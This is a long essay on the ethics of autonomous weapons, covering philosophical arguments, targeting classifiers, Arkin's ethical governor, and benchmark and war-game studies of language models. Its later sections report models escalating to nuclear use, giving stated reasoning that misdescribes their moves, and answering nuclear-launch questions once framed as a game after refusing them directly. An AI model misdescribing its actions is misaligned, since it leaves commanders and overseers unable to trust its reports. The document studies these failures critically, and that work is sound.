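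He does not think every job calls for full moral agency. In a justice system, the people who gather evidence need not know how to select a jury, and a machine likewise needs only the competence for its own role. So he and Asaro could agree about what full moral agency involves and still disagree about whether killing in war requires all of it or is a limited role, like gathering evidence.

### What a state owes the people it may kill

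In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti turned to administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, because they were dissatisfied with both sides of the debate. One side looked only at outcomes. The other held that machines should not kill, whatever the outcome, but in their view lacked a good account of why.

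They describe most modern wars as conflicts between states and non-state groups, without clear limits in space or time, which advanced armies fight among civilians in failing states or territories. In such a war, they argue, a state exercises executive power over individuals, much as a government agency does. Officials who hold that kind of power must exercise discretion before they act. A computer system that has taken over the decision does not exercise discretion, so the state fails in its duty to the people it attacks, even if the system makes no mistakes.

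To illustrate the duty, suppose the law allows a housing officer to evict tenants who are three months behind with the rent. One officer evicts all such tenants without opening their files. The law may allow each eviction, and a careful officer might have ordered most of them, but the tenants can still complain that nobody with the power to let them stay considered doing so.

This gives the argument an advantage over Asaro's, because the target need not take part in anything. A tenant who never knew about the decision has the same complaint. The duty falls entirely on the official, so it could apply to a strike on a man who does not know anyone is watching.

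Or Bassok, another legal scholar, objects that Lieblich and Benvenisti have misunderstood what an order is. He relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described orders as exclusionary reasons, meaning reasons not to act on one's own assessment of the other reasons. If a sergeant tells a private to guard the north bridge, the private is not to act on his own belief that the south bridge matters more. So soldiers under orders are not exercising administrative discretion, and the law does not require them to. They must refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, which they can recognise without reasoning like an official. An Israeli formulation quoted by the legal forum Just Security describes such orders as marked by "unlawfulness piercing the eye and revolting the heart".

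Bassok then imagines an army in which lawyers approve every order in advance. The lawyers would already have exercised discretion, so on Lieblich and Benvenisti's account no important difference would remain between a soldier and a machine. Bassok thinks one would, because a soldier may recoil from an order that the lawyers have approved. He attributes this difference to emotion rather than reason. Bassok (2016), in *Missing in Action*, had already argued that armies were losing this safeguard. Lawyers were approving more operations and soldiers no longer saw the battlefield with their own eyes, which together made soldiers more likely to carry out certain manifestly unlawful orders.

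Bassok is persuasive about privates, but the duty belongs to the state, which can fulfil it anywhere in the chain of command. A private may obey because the commander has already considered the case. The same reasoning covers some uses of autonomous weapons. A commander who sends one against a particular rocket launcher has considered that launcher. If the commander instead sends it to search a district for a week and attack anyone whose behaviour fits a profile, the commander has considered only the profile, and is in the same position as the housing officer with the three-month limit.

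The argument has two other limits. Lieblich and Benvenisti expected advanced armies to use autonomous weapons against non-state groups in virtually every case, but Ukraine has since acquired AI-enabled drones for a war against another state's army. It is also a stretch to treat a Russian tank crew as people under Ukrainian administration. That description fits the man in the proposed strike much better, since the attacker has singled him out as an individual and he may live where no other authority can protect him.

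The other limit is that discretion may not be unique to people. Software could open each file and look for exceptions, which the lazy officer did not do. To show that this would not be discretion, Lieblich and Benvenisti need a further premise about what is missing when software considers a file.

### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to supply that premise. As the blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains, they thought the usual objections to autonomous weapons were contingent on shortcomings that better technology might remove. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they offered two objections that they hoped would hold even if the technology improved.

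One argument is that morality cannot be codified, or captured in a list of rules. On this view, machines follow rules and good moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, so machines cannot exercise it and will make moral mistakes even when they have the facts right. Purves and colleagues point out that someone can accept this without being sceptical about moral principles. John Stuart Mill, who held a very general principle, wrote that no rule of conduct is free of exceptions. Kantians need judgement to formulate the maxims they test. W. D. Ross held that a person with conflicting duties can only study the situation until one duty seems more pressing.

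If Purves and colleagues are right about morality, nobody can write down a complete set of moral rules and install it in a machine. But a machine might still acquire moral judgement in another way. MacIntosh suggests that it could learn by copying people's moral reactions, even if nobody could state the principle behind them. The weapons Purves and colleagues had in mind could not diagnose an illness or pass for a human in conversation. Systems that learn from examples can now do both, though nobody wrote out the rules for either. How well such systems judge moral questions has to be tested, so this objection is as contingent as the ones it was meant to replace.

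Purves and colleagues' other objection is that a machine would not act for reasons, even if it could decide as well as a person. On one philosophical account, acting for a reason requires something like a belief that a consideration counts in favour of the act. On another, the consideration has to strike the agent as important when they think about acting. Purves and colleagues hold that AI is capable of neither.

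To show why this matters, Purves and colleagues describe two soldiers. One is a racist who enlists to fight in a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He kills many enemy soldiers and never breaks the law of war. The other is a sociopath who also kills only lawful targets, but is unmoved by any moral reason for or against killing them. An inspector would find nothing wrong in either soldier's record. Most people would still be uneasy about sending them to war, and Purves and colleagues think that an autonomous weapon is in the same position as the sociopath.

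The obvious reply is that ordinary soldiers often have bad reasons for killing, or none. Leveringhaus recalls the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian targets from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war. They received coordinates, released their bombs and flew home, and he finds it hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General. The paper describes as "staggering" both the number of war crimes that soldiers admitted or had seen go unreported and the soldiers' ignorance of what a war crime is.

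Purves and colleagues answer that an army cannot screen out every sociopath, but that foreseeing that a few will get in differs from deciding to deploy them in large numbers. Using autonomous weapons, they argue, would be like deciding to deploy them. This reply is effective against the example of soldiers who commit crimes, since no decent army adopts crime as a policy. It is weaker against the example of the pilots, because bombing from 15,000 feet was a policy.

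Philosophers also disagree about whether the killer's state of mind affects what is permissible. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions. In the agent-centred tradition, which descends from Thomas Aquinas, the permissibility of force depends on the intentions of the person who uses it. In the target-centred tradition, it depends on the target, who may be liable to attack because of responsibility for an unjust threat. Someone in the target-centred tradition can dislike the racist soldier and still hold that each of his killings, like each of the machine's, was permissible. Purves and colleagues side with the agent-centred tradition, and note that people judge a police officer's motives even when the officer is on duty. That shows that motives affect what people think of the officer, but it is less clear that a bad motive makes a justified arrest wrongful.

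In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins looked for a wrong done to the target. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only with respect to human attackers, who can understand what a life is worth. A force that attacks them with a machine breaks this tacit contract. The proposal explains how an enemy soldier could have a complaint of his own, which the racist and sociopath cases do not. But no soldier negotiated such terms, and many were conscripted. The main evidence that the contract excludes machines seems to be the same intuition that the contract was supposed to explain.

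A further objection is that the reasoning would also condemn driverless cars. If a car cannot avoid a collision and swerves towards one pedestrian and away from another, it has determined who gets hurt without acting for any reason. Purves and colleagues were aware of the possible safety benefits of such cars. They reported that Google's cars had driven more than 700,000 miles on public roads without an accident, a distance over which a human driver would expect about 2.5. One can reply that a car seldom has to choose whom to hit, whereas an autonomous weapon is designed to choose whom to attack. But the problem remains in the rare cases when a car does have to choose.

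Purves and colleagues accept the consequence and limit their claim. They say that the lack of reasons always counts against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, but that other considerations can outweigh it. In their landmine example, a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine. It would also kill fewer civilians, which has to be weighed against that objection. Likewise, an autonomous weapon that made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers might be justified.

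That concession brings them fairly close to MacIntosh, who holds that a machine should choose its own behaviour only when it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the settings where it is expected to work. He disagrees with them about the role of feeling. He writes that a judge or a nurse may need to feel something to do the job properly, but that if a killing is necessary, it may be better for the killer to do it coldly and without guilt.

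### The freedom not to kill

George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a man jump out of the enemy trench and run along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a runner at a hundred yards, but he said the trousers were also part of the reason. He had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

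The political theorist Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with others about soldiers who chose not to shoot an enemy who was bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun. None of these soldiers had a legal duty to hold fire. The most recent of the four arguments is based on these "naked soldier" cases. In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume that machines may follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do.

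1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets. It never requires them.
2. Soldiers and commanders therefore have a choice, and sometimes they hold back, whether from pity, conscience or whim.
3. An autonomous weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds has turned the permission into an instruction.
4. This removes a restraint on which the law's humanitarian purpose depends. It also takes from everyone involved the sense that things might still go differently, which is part of human dignity.
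5. So a human must be able to intervene in the targeting decision while the attack is under way.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force* describes the third step in terms of a floor and a ceiling. The law sets a ceiling on force, and people usually stay below it. A weapon with these instructions always uses as much force as the law allows, so the ceiling is also a floor. Heyns, writing after his UN report, said such weapons leave no room for moments when an attack is "lawful, but it's awful".

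Leveringhaus had reached a similar position without appealing to dignity or rights. He argues that human agency includes the ability not to carry out an order, and that nobody can revise the decision to kill once an autonomous weapon is on its way. In his view, an enemy combatant has no claim to be spared, but killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and mercy can be good without being owed.

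Heller objects that soldiers who are free to be merciful are also free to be cruel. Anyone who counts the times soldiers show compassion must also count the times they show none and kill civilians on purpose. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that they value choice itself, whatever emotion lies behind it. That may be so, but people deciding whether to use the weapon will still want to see the count, and a rough one is possible.

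Suppose that a force comes across *L* lawful targets, each of them one person, and that its soldiers spare a share *s* of them. They also kill *v* people unlawfully, while a machine in their place would kill *m* people unlawfully and spare nobody. The machine then kills more people in total whenever

*sL* > *v* − *m*.

In an invented example with 200 lawful targets, if the soldiers spare 5 per cent of them, *sL* is 10. If the soldiers unlawfully kill 12 civilians and the machine kills 4, *v* − *m* is 8. The machine therefore kills eight fewer civilians and ten more fighters than the soldiers do. Many people would accept that exchange, particularly if the ten fighters would have gone back to fighting, but others would not. In practice, *s* would be very hard to measure, because a soldier who quietly holds fire leaves no record of it.

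Heller's objection applies to *v*, the term in the inequality that includes cruelty beyond the law. A law-abiding machine would reduce *v*. Within the law, human choice can only lower the number killed, because even a cruel soldier can do no more than kill every lawful target, and the machine does that anyway.

However, a programmer could also reduce it by instructing the weapon to spare people who are asleep, bathing or half-dressed. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument about permissions. They are less sure how it would affect their argument about choice, since the weapon would still be following instructions when it spared someone. The person spared would survive either way. In practice, nobody would have thought to list the detail Orwell responded to, which was a man holding up his trousers. An enemy who learned what was on the list could also exploit it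 by sending out messengers half-dressed.

A weapon could avoid that by declining one attack in twenty at random. This raises a difficult question for Shany and Shereshevsky, because they count even "sheer whim" among the valuable ways a soldier might decide not to shoot. Such a weapon would spare as many people as the soldiers in the example, and its targets could hope until the last moment. Autonomous weapons are also less predetermined than the argument suggests. Leveringhaus points out that they are less predictable than older automated weapons, and that nobody can say in advance which tank one will attack, where, or when.

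So machines do not lack an open outcome. Random mercy may seem a poor substitute for Orwell's because Orwell stopped for a reason, which was that he recognised another person. The argument therefore returns to the disputed question of whether a machine can act for reasons.

It is also unclear whether the permission not to attack belongs to individual soldiers. The law of war leaves an army free not to attack, but the army may order a soldier to fire, and in most armies refusing a lawful order is an offence. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has made the choice that the law leaves open. Leveringhaus replies that soldiers have often not engaged the enemy even when ordered to, and that this has saved lives whether or not they had any right to hold back. He admits that modern weapons had already taken away much of that freedom, and that someone supervising an automatic system may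 have almost no chance to override it. He concludes that many accepted weapons are more troubling than people suppose, though even the pilot at 15,000 feet had to decide to press the button.

Shany and Shereshevsky see an important difference between autonomous weapons and software that only recommends targets, because a person using the software can still decline to attack. The operator in the proposed strike has that power. But Orwell held his fire partly because he could see the enemy soldier holding up his trousers as he ran, and it is hard to say what on the operator's screen would make anyone hesitate over a lawful target.

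### If machines comply better than soldiers

If an autonomous weapon broke the law of war less often than soldiers on the same missions, the claims about what machines cannot do would no longer be convincing. These include Asaro's remarks about computation and the argument that moral judgement cannot be codified, at least as far as the law's tests require such judgement.

Good performance by a machine would not weaken Asaro's constitutive claim, because he says in advance that no performance could count against it. People who do not already share his view of justice will find that unsatisfying, and his comparison with courts helps only where the decision to attack resembles a verdict on an individual. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument would hold in much the same cases. A low error rate would not answer it, because the housing officer who opened no files might have had one too.

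The arguments about right reasons and about the freedom to decline would still count as considerations to weigh against others, as Purves and colleagues say. Leveringhaus says that the humanitarian gains would have to be high, and Shany and Shereshevsky say that the arguments might give way if machines dramatically outperformed people. None of them says how many lives saved would be enough. Heyns had described an objection that no level of technical competence could overcome. Of the four arguments, only Asaro's clearly takes that form, and under the others the machine would at some point be allowed to decide.

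*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states should keep developing these weapons and should not ban them, at least for now. The concessions give this position some support, because if saving many lives could justify such a weapon, there is a reason to find out whether one could save them. They do not support using the weapon before anyone knows whether it could.

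A human signature alone would not satisfy any of the four arguments, and by their standards a strike approved after a glance is hardly better than an autonomous attack. The operator has not questioned how the rule applies to this man, exercised discretion over his case, acted for reasons that bear on it, or considered letting him live.

Better compliance with the law would not by itself answer the argument from the freedom to decline, because that argument concerns lawful attacks. A weapon that always complied with the law could still have shot the man with the trousers. To answer the argument, its makers would have to show that it also holds back from lawful killings, for something like the reasons people do. Shany and Shereshevsky found few signs that any state plans to build such a weapon.

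## How machines select targets and handle reasons

A machine could hold back from a lawful killing for a reason only if reasons influenced its output. Much targeting software does not use reasons. A classifier gives each person or object a score, and a rule-based program checks a proposed attack against a list of conditions. Language models come closer to using reasons, because they can write out the arguments for and against an attack. One system may combine all of these, with a classifier identifying the man in the proposed strike and a language model writing the recommendation that the operator reads.

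### Scores and thresholds

A classifier assigns a category to a set of measurements. In a missile, the measurements come from a radar or a camera, and the categories can be simple. Don Howard's essay *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites Britain's Brimstone missile, which can pick its own target within a set area and only has to tell battle tanks from passenger vehicles. An autonomous sentry at a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions.

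People without uniforms are harder to classify because they have to be classified by their behaviour. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes personality strikes, which target a known individual, from signature strikes, which target an unidentified person whose behaviour matches a pattern associated with militants. To automate the matching, developers take records of people whom analysts have labelled as fighters or civilians, and adjust a program until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The program then scores everyone in a new population on behaviour such as whom they phone, where they sleep and how often they change handsets, and flags those who score above a threshold. According to press accounts, Israeli software has used a similar procedure in Gaza.

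The analysts' labels may only be suspicions. If the analysts wrongly labelled some of an armed group's bookkeepers as fighters, the program will flag other bookkeepers, and a test against the same labels will count those flags as correct.

Even with perfect labels, a classifier that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that a million people live in an area and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, are combatants. The program flags 90 per cent of the combatants and only 5 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags

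0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000 combatants and 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500 civilians.

Of the 58,500 people flagged, about 15 per cent are combatants. Civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to 1, so the small share of civilians flagged by mistake far outnumbers the large share of combatants flagged correctly. An officer who hears that the program catches 90 per cent of combatants may conclude that a flagged man is 90 per cent likely to be one, when the correct figure is about 15 per cent.

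The same program would do much better in a camp of 1,000 people, half of them combatants. It would flag 450 combatants and 25 civilians, so 95 per cent of its flags would be right. Judging how far to trust a flag therefore requires knowing how common combatants are where the program is used.

If a second program with the same error rates checked the 58,500 people using unrelated data, it would correctly confirm 8,100 as combatants and wrongly confirm 2,475 civilians, raising the share of combatants to 77 per cent. This improvement depends on the data being unrelated, because two programs that both rely on a man's phone will tend to make the same mistake about him.

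The army can also raise the threshold. The following figures are invented, but any imperfect classifier involves a similar exchange.

| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Medium | 6,000 | 4,950 | 55% |
| High | 3,000 | 495 | 86% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium flags another 3,000 combatants and 4,455 civilians, or about one and a half civilians for each extra combatant. Lowering it from medium to low flags another 3,000 combatants, with about fifteen civilians for each. An engineer can report these numbers, but choosing a threshold means deciding how many civilians one is willing to flag to find another combatant. Hill and Brandt, the two commanders defending a town, faced a similar moral choice and accepted different numbers of civilian deaths for each hour of delay.

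The choice can be stated exactly if the score is a true probability *p* that the person is a combatant. Let *c* be the cost of wrongly flagging a civilian and *m* the cost of missing a combatant. Flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and not flagging has an expected cost of *pm*. Flagging is the better option when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

If wrongly flagging a civilian is as bad as missing a combatant, the threshold should be 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 is right only for someone who thinks the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second. Whoever sets the threshold accepts some such ratio, perhaps without noticing.

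The right ratio also depends on what happens to the people the program flags. If analysts only watch them for a week, a civilian flagged by mistake loses some privacy, and a low threshold may be reasonable. If the flag leads to a bombing, *c* is vastly larger. A threshold that was sensible for surveillance becomes indefensible once a commander uses the same list for attacks, even though nobody has changed the software.

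### The ethical governor

Arkin's ethical governor was an early attempt to build the law into a weapon. In 2009 he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype they had built in a robot simulator with US Army funding. They named it after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. The ethical governor sat between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, so it could block an attack but not start one.

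The governor stored prohibitions on firing and obligations to fire. The prohibitions came from the law of war or from the mission's rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may or must fire. The obligations came only from the rules of engagement. Each rule had a logical form that the program could evaluate. For example, one prohibition applied if the program had identified the target and the target was close to a cultural landmark.

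When the robot proposed an attack, the governor worked through these steps.

1. It checked whether the robot's sensors had identified the target with enough certainty, using a threshold set before the mission.
2. It blocked the attack if any prohibition applied.
3. It also blocked the attack if no obligation to fire applied.
4. It took the most effective weapon available and searched for the release position that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage.
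5. If even that damage was too high for the target's military importance, it tried a less powerful weapon. If it ran out of weapons, it did not fire.

The default was therefore to hold fire. This was a design choice, and Howard points out that another army could make firing the default. The third step is also relevant to Shany and Shereshevsky's complaint that autonomous weapons turn a permission to kill into an instruction. A robot with this governor would attack a lawful target only if its orders required it to. But when they did, it could not hold fire, so it would have shot Orwell's man with the trousers if the rules of engagement required firing on enemy soldiers.

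The design is easiest to defend where a simple rule would prevent a mistake. Howard argues that a drone built this way would not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in October 2015. Its rules would have included the coordinates of hospitals, and it would have warned any operator who tried to override it. This is an advantage over tired or frightened people, but only if someone has already identified the building as a hospital and entered its coordinates.

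The main objection to the governor is that it receives the answers to the difficult legal questions as inputs. Other software or a person must tell it whether the target is a combatant before its logic can run. For the driver with a truck of ammunition, they would have to decide beforehand whether the delivery is an integral part of an operation. The governor also needs a rate for how much damage the target's importance can justify. Hill and Brandt could each install their own rate, and the governor would apply either one without error. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged part of this, writing that their research assumed accurate target identification would become possible.

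*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) explains why supplying those inputs is hard. A computer command such as "if the value is 1, write 0" leaves nothing to interpret. A moral rule such as "always treat people with respect" implies countless narrower rules, and a person has to work out which of them fits the case. Laws fall in between, and they differ in whether they require, permit or forbid. The governor could apply the law only after people had turned it into commands.

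Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use the design. Another approach already under discussion was to let machines learn moral responses from examples, roughly as children do. Arkin objected that such a machine could not reconstruct a justification for its choices and that its operator could not reliably predict its behavior. Language models have changed this debate because they learn from examples and also produce justifications on request.

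### What language models know about the law

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Given the file on the man in the proposed strike, a current model can write a competent memorandum in favour of the attack, citing his links to fighters and the small number of neighbours. If asked, it can write an equally competent one against it, citing the weakness of phone records as evidence and the option of waiting until he leaves the house.

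Asaro's 2012 remark about computers and contradictory perspectives is therefore out of date. But judging a case takes more than being able to argue either side of it, and the evidence that models judge well is weaker than the evidence that they know the rules.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, answered 95.4 per cent correctly, and the worst, the small model Mistral 7B, answered 81.1 per cent correctly. Even strong models did less well on moral reasoning in operations and on the treatment of prisoners.

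In one sample question, an attack would probably kill fifteen civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage, and the model must identify the main legal constraint. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive and that the unit must take feasible precautions. A model can get this right without deciding whether fifteen deaths would be excessive, as a commander would have to. Another sample question is about paperwork for senior officers' financial disclosures. A high score shows knowledge of the rules but gives little indication of how a model would apply them.

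*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the commander's task by having nine models draft plans of action for 136 situations from wars since 1945, with the names disguised. Three language models marked the plans against checklists that experts in military law had drawn up from the legal principles. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 92.0 per cent of the applicable legal constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro complied with 88.5 per cent, and three models small enough to run on a laptop complied with between 31 and 38.5 per cent. The models that broke the most rules also mentioned the fewest, which suggests that they mostly missed constraints rather than recognising and ignoring them. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations.

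These scores measure agreement with checklists in which the experts had decided in advance what counted as disproportionate. All three markers were also among the nine models under test. In a smaller experiment, the same group asked five models whether plans in 27 of the situations were lawful, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. With the checklist, the models agreed with the experts in 88.9 per cent of cases. When they had to use their own legal judgement, agreement fell to 71.1 per cent, and they judged a fifth of the lawful plans unlawful. The models did much better when people had already done the interpreting, so they share some of the governor's weakness.

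Li and colleagues also tested something close to Asaro's claim. They replaced part of the information in each file with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. When 40 per cent of the information conflicted, the quality score of the best model's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.48, compared with 0.74 when the same share was deleted. The models tended to base their plans on one report and ignore the other. Asaro's claim concerned opposing arguments about what a rule means, which is a different task, and the study did not compare the models with officers working from the same files. But commanders often have to act on conflicting reports, and a plan that hides the conflict serves them worse than one that acknowledges it.

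### War games

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each game, the same model controlled all six invented countries, choosing from a menu of 30 actions over 14 turns. The menu included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps as well as on air bases. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one strike on a purely civilian target in two thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth.

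The models also chose more harmful strikes as the games went on. Drinkall assigned each target that was wholly or partly civilian an expected number of deaths, based on only three past attacks. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The absolute numbers mean little with so few cases behind them, but the rise is worrying because nothing in the law gives civilian lives less weight later in a war.

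In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it shrewd about the opponent's beliefs. Yet they escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, depending on the model, and never chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 escalated that far in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

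*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, used single decisions instead of long games. Eight models answered 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy five times each. In crises, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for one Chinese model, ERNIE, to 23 per cent for another, GLM. Nearly all of these answers chose threats. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States in the same situations. Some of that difference may reflect sound advice, because a weak state has more reason to rely on nuclear threats.

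None of this shows that a model would give bad advice about the proposed strike. A game rewards winning, and a player may make moves that an adviser would refuse to recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), for example, reports that several of its nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Companies have also replaced most of the models in these studies with stronger ones. Few studies compare models with humans, though Payne cites an earlier crisis simulation in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

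The models may continue to differ even if the particular numbers change. Bellaby asked which moral framework programmers should install in a weapon, given that Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and just war theory would produce different rules. Training gives each language model its own tendencies, even though nobody installs a framework in it. An army that picks GLM over ERNIE, or LLaMA over Gemini, makes a choice comparable to setting a classifier's threshold, and it may not find out which tendencies it chose unless it runs tests like these.

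### Whether the stated reasons do any work

Suppose a model recommends the proposed strike because, it says, the neighbouring houses are empty. A reviewer can test whether the recommendation depended on that reason by changing one line of the file, so that a family lives next door, and asking again. If the model now advises against the strike, the empty houses mattered. If it still recommends the strike, and writes that the military advantage outweighs the harm, the recommendation did not depend on the reason it first gave. The model may have had another good reason, or it may be producing arguments to fit a conclusion that something else determined. Further changes to the file could help show which.

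The opposite check is to change something that should make no difference. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* presents models with a dispute between a country with nuclear weapons and one without them, and varies only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The language of a briefing is no reason for or against a nuclear strike, so any justification these models gave left out something that affected the answer.

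Jensen and colleagues found a similar problem without changing the facts or the wording. They shuffled the order of the possible answers and left the models' usual randomness on. All five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Every answer came with a short rationale, so an adviser could have received a case for threatening nuclear war or a case against it, depending on chance. Removing the randomness would make the answers repeatable, but the adviser would then see only one rationale and would not learn that the other had been nearly as likely. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also chose nuclear use most often, although in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

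In some of Payne's games, a model's reasoning did not match its move. Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation, and in the same turn escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 chose an option called an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". A commander who read only that description would have thought the move far milder than it was.

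Evidence also suggests that written reasons have some effect. A model calculates each word from the text so far, including what it has already written, so its reasons can influence a recommendation only if it writes them first. Five of the models that Li and colleagues tested had a mode for reasoning at length before answering. When the researchers switched it on, these models' compliance with the law rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and they were more likely to check whether a target was protected before recommending an attack. In a small sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which is a relevant difference between states.

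So a model's stated reasons can bear on its answer, but they are not a reliable record of what produced it. These experiments compare only the model's outputs, so they cannot show directly what happened inside it. The operator in the proposed strike can use a well-argued recommendation as a list of points to check, but the quality of the argument is weak evidence that the recommendation would have changed if the facts had been different.

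Defenders of machines reply that human explanations are no more reliable. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, cite psychologists who think that humans often make up reasons for what they have already done. Howard uses the same point against Arkin's demand that a moral machine should be able to justify itself, and asks why anyone should expect more of robots than of people. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a commander's explanation accurately describes the decision, but it doesn't make a machine's explanation any more trustworthy. If neither can be taken at face value, both need to be tested by changing the facts and checking whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. An army can test an officer this way as well as a model.

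### Understanding and reliable performance

If a machine passed such tests as well as good officers do, some people would say that nothing important was missing. On this view, which Arkin and Howard share, a weapon needs only to do better than the average human soldier. Umbrello and colleagues go furthest, arguing that sufficiently advanced weapons programmed to follow the laws of war should replace human soldiers entirely, because machines do not tire, panic or want revenge. They also endorse the claim that humans can reason logically only in very limited situations. That claim weakens their own proposal, since humans would have to decide the machines' rules. MacIntosh's answer is that people reason better at leisure than under fire. This would help Umbrello and colleagues, but they would have to give up the claim that people can rarely reason logically.

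Schieman thinks that judging soldiers and machines only by their performance overlooks soldiers' understanding of the law of war. With rare exceptions, even soldiers who break that law understand what it requires of them. In his view that understanding is morally important even when they use it badly, and machines have generally lacked it. He quotes a colleague's remark that machines "aren't even stupid". He calls it an empirical question whether machines will always lack this understanding. He assumes that a weapon can be ethical only if it can follow the law, and his arguments are about how demanding that requirement is. Language models can already interpret abstract rules far better than the programs he had in mind, so the difficulty of interpreting rules is no longer a good reason to think that machines cannot understand the law.

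Bellaby distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. A weapon acts autonomously if it works without supervision within limits that people have set. To have autonomy, it would have to reflect on those limits and be able to reject them. He argues that weapons that only act autonomously are not full moral agents, and that weapons with autonomy would be too unpredictable to use. The claim about unpredictability is less convincing. Soldiers can also reject their orders, and armies use them anyway, partly because a soldier who refuses to commit an atrocity is worth having. The worry with a machine is that nobody knows which orders it would reject.

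That worry suggests what understanding could add even for someone who cares only about results. Armies can test a system on a limited number of cases, and war will produce others. Suppose that a weapon must not fire on more than one in a thousand people who are trying to surrender. If its true error rate were exactly one in a thousand, the chance of its making no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials would be

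0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

It would therefore need to complete about 3,000 trials without an error before its developers could be reasonably confident that it met the standard. A perfect record on 136 cases, the number that Li and colleagues used, would rule out only error rates above about 2 per cent. The trials would also have to resemble the war in which the weapon is used, including whatever the enemy invents to deceive it.

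Armies trust an officer who has handled a few dozen cases well, without requiring 3,000 trials, because they assume that someone who understands why a surrendering soldier is protected will recognise an unfamiliar way of surrendering. That assumption is sometimes wrong, but people have long experience of how other people make mistakes. They have much less experience with language models, which can state a rule correctly and then change their answer when the options are reordered. Until that changes, people would need a far longer record from a machine than from an officer to trust it as much. Someone who holds the authority version of the argument would not accept even that record.

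## What rich information does to the operator's judgement

Even if a machine built up a long enough record and distinguished fighters from civilians better than good officers do, Asaro would still keep it as an adviser. He thinks any automated process, "even if measurably better than human performance", should go through human review before it starts a use of lethal force.

If the machine is the better judge, it is hard to say what the reviewer is for. A reviewer who always follows the machine changes nothing, and one who overrules it whenever they disagree makes the decisions less accurate. If the machine is right in 90 per cent of cases and the reviewer in 80 per cent, the army's final decisions will be right in only 80 per cent.

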